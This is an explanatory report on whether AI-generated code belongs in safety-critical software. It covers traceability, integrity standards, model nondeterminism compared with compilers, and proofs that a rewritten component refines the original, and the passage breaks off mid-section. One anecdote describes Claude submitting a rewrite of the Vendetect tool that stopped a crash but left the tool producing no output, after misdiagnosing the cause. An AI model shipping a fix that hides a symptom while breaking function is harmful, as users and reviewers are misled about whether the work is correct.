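# AI-generated code in safety-critical software: nondeterminism, equivalence, verification and the case for hand-written code

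## What must safety-critical software show before it is used, and where does AI-written code come in?

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can cause death, injury or serious damage. It moves the control surfaces of aircraft, applies the brakes in cars and sets the dose in drug pumps. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of it, either directly or through code generators whose rules they had written. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, now write code too, and companies have begun to use them for embedded software, which runs inside a machine rather than on a general-purpose computer. Whether such code belongs in a brake controller depends on the evidence the manufacturer must produce before the software is used. Engineers and regulators worked out most of the requirements for that evidence long before AI could write a program.

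### What counts as safety-critical

Under NASA's *Software Safety Standard*, which the agency has since replaced, software safety becomes vital if the system can lead to injury, death, loss of major equipment or damage to the environment. Because this depends on the system rather than the program alone, a routine that averages ten numbers can be harmless in a spreadsheet but safety-critical in a drug pump that uses the average to set a dose.

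On 30 October 2025 a fault appeared on JetBlue flight 1230, operated by an Airbus A320-family aircraft. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, attributed the fault to a weakness that a software update had introduced in the elevator aileron computer, which helps control pitch and roll. Airbus (2025) explained that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The company asked airlines to make immediate software or hardware changes to around 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025), and aircraft without the change had to stay on the ground after the deadline. Neither Airbus nor EASA attributed the update to AI.

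Driver-assistance software can apply a car's brakes, and it can kill someone by failing to detect a pedestrian or by braking hard for no reason on a motorway. The software in a hospital infusion pump converts a prescription into motor speed, and a misplaced decimal point can result in ten times the prescribed dose.

### One requirement, from hazard to test

Suppose a company builds a robot arm that works beside people, and one requirement is that the arm must cut motor power within 50 ms of a stop signal. Safety engineers derive this requirement by listing hazards, in this case a crushed hand. They give the requirement an identifier, say STOP-01, and record which hazard it controls.

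The designers then divide up the 50 ms. The controller reads the stop input every 10 ms, so a signal may wait that long before the program registers it. Filtering out electrical noise takes another 10 ms, running the code takes 1 ms, and the power relay takes 20 ms to open. The total is 41 ms, which leaves 9 ms to spare. This written budget is evidence, before anyone writes code, that the design can meet the requirement.

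A programmer writes the function that reads the input and opens the relay, and puts STOP-01 in the comment above it. Automatic checkers compare the source code with rules such as MISRA C, a widely used rule set for critical C programs, and the team keeps the reports. A compiler translates the source into processor instructions. The 1 ms allowance applies to those instructions, so engineers have to measure or calculate how long the compiled program takes to run on the real processor. They also archive the compiler version and its settings, because someone may have to rebuild the identical program ten years later.

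Someone other than the programmer now reads the code and checks it against STOP-01. A reviewer can notice that the function ignores the stop signal while the arm calibrates itself, which a timing measurement in normal operation would miss. Testers then send stop signals in every operating mode and measure how long the arm takes to lose power. The test oracle is whatever determines whether a test result is correct, and it may be a specification, an expected value or another program. For STOP-01, the oracle is the time limit in the requirement, so 43 ms passes and 57 ms fails.

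Traceability is the set of recorded links between all these items. Engineers can follow the links forwards to check that each requirement has code and tests, and backwards to find code that doesn't correspond to any requirement. The links also limit the work after a change, since an engineer who swaps the relay can look up which budget and tests depend on it.

Real projects keep these links in a form that a program can read. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes code from the car supplier AUMOVIO, where comments above functions cite requirement identifiers and a separate database holds each requirement's full text. In the paper's worked example, a function that checks engine data has a requirement that engine speed stay between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute. The line of code that rejects other values carries that requirement's identifier.

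Companies need this paperwork because they usually can't run the finished product long enough to show that it is safe. A driver-assistance architect interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) works towards a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one in 100 million hours. Assuming a constant failure rate, showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone takes about 300 million hours without a failure. A thousand vehicles driving day and night would need 34 years, and if the software changed, the earlier hours might no longer be valid evidence. Manufacturers therefore combine test results with evidence about how people specified, built and checked the program.

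A complete set of records for STOP-01 can show that the software meets the requirement, but not that 50 ms is the right limit. An arm moving at 2 metres per second travels 10 cm in that time, so it can injure a worker whose hand is 5 cm away even when the software meets the requirement. Verification checks that the software meets its requirements, while validation checks that the requirements describe a system that safely does what people need. In *Beyond Code*, a workshop report for the Computing Research Association, Burns, Elbaum and colleagues (2026) expect AI to shift engineering effort towards requirements because code is becoming so easy to produce. Even if a model writes the stop function in seconds, engineers still have to validate the 50 ms limit.

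### Integrity levels

Engineers assign software an integrity level based on the harm a failure could do. This level sets how rigorous development and verification must be. Sun and Staron (2026) name the main standards for aircraft, cars and machinery in *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*. Medical devices have their own standards.

| Field | Standard | Grades, lowest to highest | What the highest grade covers |
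|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aircraft | DO-178C | DAL E to DAL A | Failures that could bring down the aircraft |
| Cars | ISO 26262 | ASIL A to ASIL D | Likely situations with life-threatening injuries that the driver can hardly prevent |
| Industrial machinery | IEC 61508 | SIL 1 to SIL 4 | Functions that must provide the greatest reduction in risk |
| Medical devices | IEC 62304 | Class A to Class C | Possible death or serious injury |

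Grade A is the strictest in aviation but the mildest in cars and medical devices. The engine-speed function in AUMOVIO's example is graded ASIL-D. Stricter grades require more independent review and more thorough testing. A team that wants to skip checks on a development tool's output also needs separate evidence that the tool is trustworthy, a requirement known as tool qualification.

### Language models and coding agents

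A large language model (LLM) writes text or code one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution it computes from the text so far. On its own, an LLM only returns text, so it may produce a stop function that looks right but has never been compiled or run.

A coding agent is an LLM run in a loop in which it edits files, runs tools and responds to the results. Given STOP-01, an agent might write the function and run the compiler. If the compiler reports an undefined variable, the agent adds the message to the model's next input, and the model produces a corrected version. The agent then runs the tests and repeats the process until they pass or it reaches a limit. An engineer at one of the four companies that Sun and Staron studied said that an LLM with access to the compiler "becomes much better". But a compiler will accept a grammatically correct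 program that cuts the power after 500 ms, and only a test that measures the delay will reject it.

Who starts the checks also matters. Zinovyeva and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon Web Services, built an assistant for AUMOVIO with three tools: generate, edit and verify. The agent can call all three, but engineers can also run the verify tool themselves on any code, including hand-written code, because the researchers consider a check unreliable if the agent can skip it.

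### Three ways to use a model

In its most limited use, the model completes a statement or a short block while the engineer types, and the engineer usually knows what should come next. *Model-Assisted and Human-Guided* (2025) surveyed software professionals in general, and 83% said they treat generated code as a reference and modify it. A tired engineer may accept a plausible but wrong line, such as one with "less than" where the design needs "less than or equal to". Review and testing continue as before, and they have caught such mistakes by human programmers for decades.

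Writing a whole component from requirements is a larger step. With no earlier program to compare against, the requirements have to serve as the oracle, and they are rarely complete. For example, STOP-01 does not cover a stop signal that flickers on and off, so a test derived from it will not show how the model's code behaves in that case. Burns and colleagues call natural language a lossy medium because unstated constraints are lost between what a person wants and what the code does.

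Asking the same model to write the tests makes this worse, because the same misreading can then affect both the code and the tests. A telecoms architect told Bosch and colleagues that separate systems should generate the code and the safeguards, since otherwise "you test what you implemented and not what you should". Companies have long kept developers and testers apart for the same reason.

In a rewrite, the model receives an existing component and produces a new version, perhaps in another programming language or for a new processor. The original can serve as the test oracle. Engineers feed both versions the same inputs and look for differences, and they may have years of service records for the old one. Agreement is limited evidence, because a faithful copy reproduces the original's faults, and two programs can agree on a million inputs and differ on the next. Old code may also lack written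 requirements, so nobody can say which of its behaviors matter. Burns and colleagues nonetheless recommend research on AI translation of legacy code, partly because engineers can check several implementations of the same function against one another. They also report that successful AI adoption has lagged in older systems, where a rewrite would be most useful.

### How far AI-written code has entered the field

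Burns and colleagues cite surveys that put adoption of AI tools among software developers between 83.5% and 90% in 2025. They add that doubts about accuracy still limit use in safety-critical work. Figures for safety-critical work are patchier and measure different things.

On 28 April 2026 Mary Barra, chief executive of General Motors, told investors that AI generates nearly 90% of the code written by the company's autonomy team. That team is developing a version of the Super Cruise driving system, due in 2028, that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, according to Jalopnik's *Almost 90% Of GM's Next-Gen Super Cruise Code Is AI-Generated* (2026). AI-written code is therefore being used in a project where errors could kill. The figure does not separate code that will run in the car from code for simulators and test tools, or show how engineers review either.

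Interviews suggest more caution elsewhere. Bosch and colleagues spoke to eighteen senior practitioners in March and April 2026. A development lead at an aviation software vendor reported that AI generates 22% of its production code, but the product plans airline crews and does not fly aircraft. The architect with the 10⁻⁸ target said that his field lacks the tools and methods to build an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Sun and Staron's ten experts, all from embedded-software companies, keep engineers in charge of validating generated code. One said that a developer "cannot just take the code" and has to rewrite it. In mid-2025, *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (2025), a review of about 60 research works, concluded that the car industry was only beginning to adopt generative AI tools, mainly to generate code.

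In AUMOVIO's trial, nine developers used the assistant for two weeks on their own production tasks. Four used it daily and four rarely, and only one said its output always conformed to the coding rules. The trial showed that developers were interested but wary. It did not measure the rate of adoption, because the researchers did not record how much generated code entered the product.

The large surveys of embedded software as a whole come from companies with a commercial interest. RunSafe Security, which sells protection for embedded systems, surveyed more than 200 professionals in the United States, Britain and Germany in 2025. According to Design & Development Today's *Report Details AI and Security Gaps for Embedded Software*, 80.5% currently used AI tools and 83.5% had deployed AI-generated code to production. The second figure is higher, which suggests that some respondents had stopped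 using the tools or had read the questions loosely. The products include medical equipment and vehicles, according to Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development*. The 83.5% would include a respondent who had deployed a pump with an AI-written display menu and hand-written dosing code.

Black Duck, which sells code-scanning tools, surveyed over 750 developers for its 2025 report and found that 89% of teams used AI coding assistants. A quarter of the organisations prohibited them, but three quarters of those, or almost one in five organisations overall, admitted that developers used them anyway. This may be a serious problem for safety-critical work, because an assessor could be told in good faith that AI did not write a component when it did.

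Developers do not always check AI-generated code, at least in ordinary software. In a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells code-verification tools, 96% said they do not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, while 48% said they always check it before committing it to the shared codebase, as LeadDev's *You can’t verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) reports. Safety-critical teams cannot skip the check, so for them more code means more review. Jan Reich of the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE sees little point in developing software much faster if the safety case, the assurance case for safety, then lags months behind. His institute belongs to AI4SDV, a European project with more than 50 partners that expects AI to support up to 80% of vehicle engineering tasks in the long term, according to idw's *Fraunhofer IESE Brings Safety Engineering to Trustworthy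 AI-Assisted Development of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026). The project also plans to use AI to link safety cases across documents and analyse the effects of changes, so AI would help produce the safety evidence as well as the code.

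## How does generating code with a language model differ from compiling it?

After the programmer of STOP-01 writes the C source, a compiler turns it into processor instructions. Reviewers read the C but seldom examine the instructions as closely, because they trust the compiler to preserve the program's meaning. Some developers expect people to trust language models in the same way soon. An engineer would write requirements in English, a model would turn them into C, and nobody would read the C. Evan Sultanik writes in *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, a December 2025 essay for the security company Trail of Bits, that he heard this argument repeatedly at a conference of AI engineers in New York. People making the argument compared today's sceptics to the assembly programmers who resisted C forty years ago.

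Once a language model has generated the C code for a brake controller, the code can run without the model and behaves as it would if a person had typed it. The comparison with compiling is therefore about what engineers know about how the output relates to the input. They know a good deal about this after compiling code but much less after generating it, and the usual explanation, that a model's output varies from run to run, accounts for only part of the difference.

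### What a compiler guarantees

A compiler changes a program's form but must preserve what it does. This requirement, called semantic preservation, needs a careful definition because a source program can allow more than one behaviour. For example, C does not fix the order in which a function call's arguments are evaluated. If a call has two arguments and evaluating each one prints a word, either order is correct and the compiler can choose.

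Observable behaviour means what someone outside the program can detect: the inputs it reads, the outputs it produces, and whether it finishes, runs for ever or crashes. Write S for the source program, T for the translated program and B(·) for the set of observable behaviours a program can have. The compiler's contract is then:

If S has no undefined behaviour, B(T) ⊆ B(S).

In words, everything the compiled program can do is something the source allows. The compiled program may do less. For example, a compiler that always evaluates the left argument first removes one of the two permitted outputs. The contract also doesn't cover anything B leaves out, such as the choice of processor registers and the running time, so the engineers on STOP-01 had to check the 1 ms allowance on the compiled program.

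Undefined behaviour is a case for which the language standard sets no result. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, count 191 kinds in the 1999 C standard, including the use of a null pointer and the overflow of a signed integer. Compilers use this freedom to produce faster code. Several compilers they examined treated the test (x + 1) > x as always true, yet computed the largest integer plus one as the most negative integer. These results contradict each other, but the standard permits both. In another case they cite, a routine tidy-up of Google code introduced a shift by 32 places on a machine with 32-bit integers. The standard doesn't define that shift, and the compiler reduced a security check to an instruction that does nothing. This wasn't a compiler bug, because a compiler has to preserve the meaning of source code only if the code avoids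 undefined behaviour.

### How well real compilers keep the contract

Yang and colleagues spent three years looking for violations. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour and choices the standard leaves open, so each program should give one result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the checksums these produced. A mismatch meant that at least one compiler was wrong.

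"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes a testing project that reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler tested, including several that companies routinely use for safety-critical embedded systems, crashed on some valid inputs and silently produced wrong code for others. The version of GCC that shipped with one release of Ubuntu Linux mistranslated a five-line function so that it reported 1 as greater than 255. Switching off optimisation is a common precaution, but eleven of the wrong-code bugs in GCC and LLVM, the two big open-source compilers, appeared with optimisation off.

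Such failures were rare by the end of the study. LLVM 2.8 compiled 0.0002% of a million random programs wrongly. That figure makes the compiler look a little more reliable than it was, because its developers had been fixing the bugs that Csmith found. The C standard determined the right answer in each case, so the developers could recognise a fault and correct it for everyone who used the compiler.

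CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C, comes with a mathematical proof of the contract. CompCert's *Context and motivations* states the theorem for all source programs: if the compiler produces code without reporting an error, the code's observable behaviour is one of those possible for the source. CompCert's developers checked the proof with Coq, a program that verifies each logical step. Another CompCert version of the theorem says that the compiled code's behaviour "improves on" an allowed one, which covers a compiled program that does something sensible where the source would have gone wrong. Blazy (2016) puts the condition about undefined behaviour directly into the theorem. Her example of critical software for such a compiler is the fly-by-wire code of the Airbus A380 and A400M, some 3,600 files, mostly generated from block diagrams.

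Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six years of processor time. The wrong code they found came from parts of the compiler that the proof did not cover or from a description it relied on. One function returned 0 instead of 1 because of a fault in the front end, which the proof did not then cover. Another bug arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. In the middle of the compiler, which optimises the code, they found none of the bugs they had found in every other compiler. A machine-checked proof is therefore strong evidence about the part it covers, but engineers still have to trust the descriptions of C and of the processor that it starts from.

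A compiler can fully meet the contract without being deterministic, which means always giving the same output for the same input. A build may record the date or the name of the folder it ran in, or it may join files in whatever order the disk lists them. The resulting programs differ in their bytes but do the same thing.

### From scores to tokens

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how a language model, unlike a compiler, generates code by picking one token at a time. The model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands. A formula converts the scores to probabilities, and a separate piece of software, the decoder, picks one token.

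Suppose the model is writing a check that the robot arm lost power in time, and the text so far ends with "if (delay_ms". Only four tokens are serious candidates, and they have the scores that Hydari and Iqbal use in their own worked example: 2.5 for "<=", 1.35 for "<", 1.0 for "==" and −1.0 for ">". The probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the token's score and T is the temperature, a setting that the user or the service chooses. At T = 1 the four exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368. They add up to 19.125, so "<=" has a probability of 12.182 / 19.125, or 63.7%. Dividing the scores by a smaller T stretches the differences between them, and a larger T shrinks the differences.

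| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| <= | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| < | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| == | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| > | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The decoder chooses a token by laying the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and drawing a pseudo-random number in that range. At T = 1, a draw of 0.41 selects "<=", while a draw of 0.70 selects "<", which makes the program reject a delay of exactly 50 ms. Many services first discard the least likely tokens, which would remove ">" here, but the decoder would still choose randomly among the rest.

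Small chances of choosing a less likely token add up over a whole function. If the most likely token had a 99% probability at each of 200 steps, the model would choose it every time in only about 13% of runs. Each chosen token also becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next scores, so an early "for" in place of "while" leads to a differently built loop.

The draws come from an algorithm that starts from a number called the seed. With the same seed, model, text and arithmetic, the decoder makes the same draws and produces the same code. Sampling is therefore repeatable in principle, as Hydari and Iqbal demonstrate with two copies of GPT-2, a small early model, running on an ordinary processor.

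### Why temperature zero is not enough

As T approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the highest-scoring token. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so most software simply takes the top token every time, which removes the random draw. Some services do not let users set the temperature, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that this is true of OpenAI's GPT-5.

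Output still varies at temperature zero because of how computers do arithmetic. A computer stores a limited number of digits for each number, around 16 in the common format, and rounds after each step, so the order of the steps can change the answer. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first sum, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1 because the large numbers cancel first.

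A language model's rounding can differ from run to run, mainly because the server handles a varying number of requests at once. It groups requests that arrive together into a batch, whose size depends on what other customers are doing. The routines that run the model usually add numbers in a fixed order for a given batch size, but a different size can change the order and therefore the rounding. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, showed this in September 2025, and Willison (2025) quotes the finding in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Many engineers had previously blamed parallel hardware, because a graphics processor adds thousands of numbers at once and they thought the order depended on which part finished first.

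*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes how batch size can change a model's output. Multiplying matrices involves adding up long lists of products. With a small batch, the routine may split each list into pieces, add the pieces in parallel and then combine them, to keep the whole processor busy. A larger batch keeps the processor busy without this splitting, so the routine may add each list straight through. The two totals differ in their last digits. This usually has no effect on the text, but it can swap the order of two tokens whose scores are almost equal.

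Thinking Machines sent a model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions, according to a forum summary of the work, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Chugh reports in *Batch-Invariant Kernels* that where the completions first differed, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both phrases are acceptable, but the text that followed them was different. Gond and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ran 350 requests to a Llama model, first alone and then on a busy server. The outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens but had almost nothing in common after the first mismatch.

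The remedy is to make the routines batch-invariant, which *CoRun* (2026) defines as giving a request the same output whatever other requests share the batch and wherever it sits among them. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that all 1,000 completions were identical with such routines, but with a slowdown of about 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for running models on servers, cut the average slowdown to 34.35%. The slowdown can affect other users too. When Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests together, one of which needed repeatable output, the server's total speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their system avoids most of this slowdown by generating at full speed, rechecking short stretches with a fixed order of addition and redoing any that don't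 match.

Engineers who run a model on their own machines can turn on batch invariance, which is an optional setting in vLLM, another widely used serving program (*Batch Invariance*, vLLM documentation). Customers of a commercial service usually can't, and their outputs can also vary for reasons other than batch size. Servers save computation by storing the results for the opening of a prompt and reusing them when a later request begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) attributes differences in output to this reuse, even when each request runs alone. Companies also update hosted models without changing the version name, as *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) warns. It cites a check of 18 papers that used OpenAI models and had published their materials. Five had materials complete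 enough to run, but rerunning them did not fully reproduce the original results of any paper.

A coding agent adds its own sources of variation. For example, if a test times out on a busy machine, the agent may make a different edit next.

### How much the code varies

Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, measured how much model output varied at temperature zero on one programming task, a priority queue (a data structure that gives quick access to the most urgent item). Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each produced the same file every time. Claude Opus 4.6, a larger and more recent model, produced between 6 and 11 variants per experiment, and Mistral Medium produced 50 different files in 50 runs.

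All the Opus 4.6 variants passed every test, differing in variable names, comments and the arrangement of the code. Jacopin concludes that nondeterminism has no bearing on quality, but his results for Mistral Medium don't fully support this. All 50 of its Python files worked, but only 31 of 50 compiled in Rust, a stricter language, so the same prompt produced a working program on some runs and not on others. Variants that pass every test could also differ in ways the tests don't check, and the task, a priority queue, is a textbook exercise that probably appeared many times in the models' training data.

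Variation seems less harmless when a change in wording changes the claim. In *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025), models tried to identify the faulty lines in Java programs, 13 times per case at temperature zero. GPT-4.1 mini's answers varied in 42% of cases on a set of small exercises, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's varied in 87% of cases on bugs from real projects. An engineer who asked only once would have had no sign that a second request might produce different lines.

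*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) tested models on ordinary prompts rather than code and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. At temperature zero, the result was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for a Llama model on a local machine, or about seven and three different answers in 30 runs. A perfectly repeatable model would score 0.03, since it would give one answer across all 30. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer.

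Agents vary in how often they succeed as well as in what they write. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites work by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, who collected 60,000 records of agents at work. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run they counted, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Averages can still be steady when individual results change. In *Validating Formal Specifications*, GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 requirements three times and succeeded about 96% of the time in each round, although the number of valid tests changed for ten of the requirements. A steady average helps someone choose a tool, but it does not show a manufacturer whether the particular program it ships is a good one.

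### One line of C, translated

So far the input has been a request in English. Sultanik's essay for Trail of Bits also tries an input with a precise meaning, a C function that adds one to an integer:

```c
int increment(int n) {
    return n + 1;
}
```

He asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate it into Python. All three gave the same answer:

```python
def increment(n: int) -> int:
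    return n + 1
```

On most machines a C int has 32 bits, so its largest value is 2,147,483,647. The two functions agree for n up to 2,147,483,646. If n is 2,147,483,647, the addition in C overflows, which is undefined behaviour. Python's integers grow as needed, so the Python function returns 2,147,483,648. None of the models' outputs mentioned the difference.

This translation is acceptable under the compiler's contract because Python gives the right answer wherever C defines one, and any result is allowed where C doesn't. Sultanik objects that the old program's owners may depend on behavior that the C standard leaves undefined. Their compiler may have wrapped the result around to −2,147,483,648, and another part of the system may rely on that value.

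A robot controller that counts milliseconds from startup will reach the limit after almost 25 days. If the old code wrapped round and the rest of the system stores the count in 32 bits, the Python value won't fit. If engineers restart the robot every week, the difference never matters. Neither a model nor a person can tell from the two lines of C which situation applies. Switching to a language closer to embedded work, such as Rust, does not avoid the choice. By default, Rust stops the program on overflow in a debug build and wraps the number round in a release build.

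Three models from three companies gave the same translation, so variation between runs is not the cause of any errors in it.

### Is nondeterminism the problem?

Sultanik nonetheless names determinism as the fundamental difference between compilers and language models. In his account, each step from assembly to C to Python hid more detail from the programmer but kept two properties that language models lack: the same source gave the same program, and the program kept the source's meaning.

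Sultanik adds a case from his own work. Vendetect, a tool he wrote to detect copied code, crashed for a developer, who asked Claude for help. Claude attributed the crash to a recursive function, one that calls itself, and submitted a rewrite. The rewrite stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced any output. The real cause was a pair of files whose names differed only in capital letters, which the Mac's file system treated as the same. Recursion can exhaust memory in Python, but this function never recursed more than a few levels deep, which was not apparent from the code.

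In *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, Isaac Vando also rejects the comparison with compilers, but his reason is that "programming languages have semantics; prompts don't". If a program doesn't behave as the 892-page Java specification says it should, someone can find the bug in the Java tools and fix it, whereas a disappointing answer to a prompt violates no specification. Vando uses two examples to argue that nondeterminism isn't the real difference. He first imagines a compiler that picks processor registers at random. Every build would differ, but programmers could use the compiler as before because every build would still do what the source specifies. He then runs a small Llama model at temperature zero, and again with a fixed seed. It returned the same one-sentence story each time he ran his script, but nobody would trust its code more because of that.

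Alperen Keles reaches a similar view by supposing that models stop making outright mistakes. A vast number of programs would still fit a request for a note-taking app. The model would have to choose how the app stores data, treats unusual cases and handles errors, and the user might not notice those choices. STOP-01 leaves the same kind of gap for a flickering stop signal. One program could meet the written requirement by cutting the power at the first flicker, and another could meet it while restarting its noise filter at each flicker and letting the arm keep moving.

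On correctness, Vando and Keles have the better argument. The contract B(T) ⊆ B(S) compares a source with its translation, not one run of the compiler with another, and Vando's random compiler satisfies it. The contract can't be applied to even a perfectly repeatable language model, because an English prompt has no agreed set of allowed behaviours to serve as B(S). Sultanik's examples also support this argument. The three models agreed on the increment function, and Claude's repair of Vendetect would have been just as wrong if it had come out the same every time.

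Repeatability also applies only to identical inputs. When Nicholson replaced words with synonyms at temperature zero, her measure of distinct answers rose from 0.24 to 0.57 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.09 to 0.27 for the Llama model. An engineer who corrects a spelling mistake in a requirement could get a different program even from a fully repeatable model, whereas correcting one in a C comment does not change how the compiled program behaves.

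The line between prompts and programs is less sharp than Vando draws it, though. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* points out that programmers have always relied on vague descriptions. They build on other people's libraries after reading a short introduction and a few function names, and guess the rest. A safety team can at least keep to one version of a library and test it. More important for safety-critical work, a prompt can contain something that does have semantics, such as an existing program to be rewritten. Engineers can then state what a correct translation would be, as they can for the increment function once they have decided what should happen on overflow. They have no guarantee that the model has produced a correct translation, but translation validation, which checks each translation after it is made, can provide one for a single output without requiring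 trust in the translator.

### What repeatability is good for

Determinism has some uses in safety-critical projects, which have to keep records that others can check. Vando calls it completely irrelevant to trust, which may be a fair summary for an app.

Repeatable generation helps engineers trace the cause of an error. If an agent deletes the line that handles a stop signal during calibration, they can rerun the session, changing one thing at a time, to find out whether the prompt, the model or a tool's output led to the deletion. Hydari and Iqbal point out that, besides a seed, the team must have kept the full text that the model received, the results from each tool and the state of the files. Baltes and colleagues ask researchers for similar records, including model versions, settings and session logs.

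Repeatability also helps with audits, because an assessor can check that a component came from the declared model and prompt by generating it again and comparing the files. Without repeatability, the assessor has to rely on the company's logs. Evidence about a repeatable tool is also easier to gather, since testing the tool on one input shows what it will do with that input next time. This helps the makers of qualified code generators, which manufacturers may use with fewer checks on the output.

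Configuration control depends largely on what the company treats as its source. If a model wrote the C for STOP-01, the team can archive the C and the compiler and rebuild from them later without the model. A programmer who wrote the same function twice, a year apart, would be unlikely to produce the same text either, and no project has ever needed that. But if the company keeps only the prompt and generates fresh code for each release, as some enthusiasts for the compiler comparison propose, every release would be a new program, and the reviews, timing measurements and tests of the previous one would no longer apply. A repeatable model would solve this only while the company could run exactly the same model, which for a hosted service is up to the supplier.

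Repeatability does not make generated code correct, and it can hide a gap in the requirements. If engineers generate the stop function ten times and get three different ways of handling a flickering signal, they learn that STOP-01 needs another sentence. A perfectly repeatable model would handle the signal the same way all ten times, and the engineers might mistake that agreement for evidence that the handling is correct.

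## What can be proved about a component that a model has rewritten?

When a model rewrites an existing component, engineers can compare the new program with the old one and try to prove that the replacement is correct for every permitted input, including inputs nobody thought to test. Several research groups obtained such proofs for AI-written code in 2026, and models wrote many of the proofs. How useful these proofs are to a safety team depends on exactly what they prove, which is easiest to see with a one-line function.

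### Equivalence and refinement

Many embedded programs look up values in a sorted table, such as the motor current for a given load, by repeatedly halving the range where the value could be. This method, binary search, needs the position halfway between two others. Suppose the old C code adds the two positions and halves the sum, while a model's rewrite adds half the distance to the lower position:

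```c
int mid_old(int lo, int hi) { return (lo + hi) / 2; }
int mid_new(int lo, int hi) { return lo + (hi - lo) / 2; }
```

The two formulas are equivalent in school algebra but not in C with 32-bit integers, where division drops the fraction. For lo = −3 and hi = 0, the old function computes −3 / 2 and returns −1, while the new one computes −3 + 3 / 2 and returns −2.

The functions also overflow on different inputs. With lo = 1,500,000,000 and hi = 2,000,000,000, the sum does not fit in 32 bits, so the old function has undefined behaviour, while the new one returns 1,750,000,000. Java's standard library used the old formula in its binary search for about nine years before the overflow broke someone's program. With lo = −2,000,000,000 and hi = 2,000,000,000, the new function overflows and the old one correctly returns 0.

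Two programs are functionally equivalent if they give the same outputs for every permitted input. A new program refines an old one if it does only what the old one allowed, though it may define cases that the old one left undefined. Refinement applies the compiler's contract to two versions of a component, requiring that B(new) ⊆ B(old).

Both definitions depend on the precondition, which specifies the permitted inputs. If it permits all pairs of integers, the midpoint functions are not equivalent and neither refines the other. But positions in a table are never negative, and the search needs a midpoint only while the lower position does not exceed the upper one, so the precondition can be 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi.

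The difference d = hi − lo is then zero or more. The sum lo + hi equals 2·lo + d, and halving it gives lo + d / 2, the new function's formula, with the fraction dropped in both cases. The subtraction cannot overflow because d is no larger than hi, and the result cannot overflow because it lies between lo and hi. The two functions therefore agree wherever the old one's sum fits in 32 bits. Where the sum does not fit, the new function returns the true midpoint and the old one has undefined behaviour. The new function therefore refines the old one under this precondition.

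A replacement part must be shown to refine the old one. Requiring equivalence would rule out the new midpoint function because it fixes an overflow in the old one. Sometimes the rest of the system relies on what the old part did in a case that C leaves undefined, such as a millisecond counter wrapping round. Engineers should then compare the new part with the old compiled program instead of the C source, because the processor defines the result of every addition.

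They also have to write down the precondition and check every caller against it. If a colleague later uses the new function to find the midpoint between −3 °C and 0 °C, the proof does not cover that call. Requiring only that the numbers be non-negative would not be enough, because for lo = 3 and hi = 0 the old function returns 1 and the new one returns 2.

### Why no algorithm can compare every pair

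No tool can correctly report, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. If one existed, it could also determine whether any program P finishes on any input x. It would only have to compare a program that ignores its own input, runs P on x and then returns 0 with a program that returns 0 straight away. These two are equivalent exactly when P finishes on x. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program and input. In 1953 Henry Rice proved more generally that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, whether what a program computes has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does.

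Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it still allows proofs about two particular ones, such as the algebra above. Real controllers have finite memory, so in principle a computer could compare two programs by trying every possible case. This is impractical even for the midpoint functions, whose two 32-bit inputs make 2⁶⁴ pairs. Testing a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years. Practical tools instead reason about many inputs at once, but they sometimes fail to reach an answer.

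### Asking a solver for a counterexample

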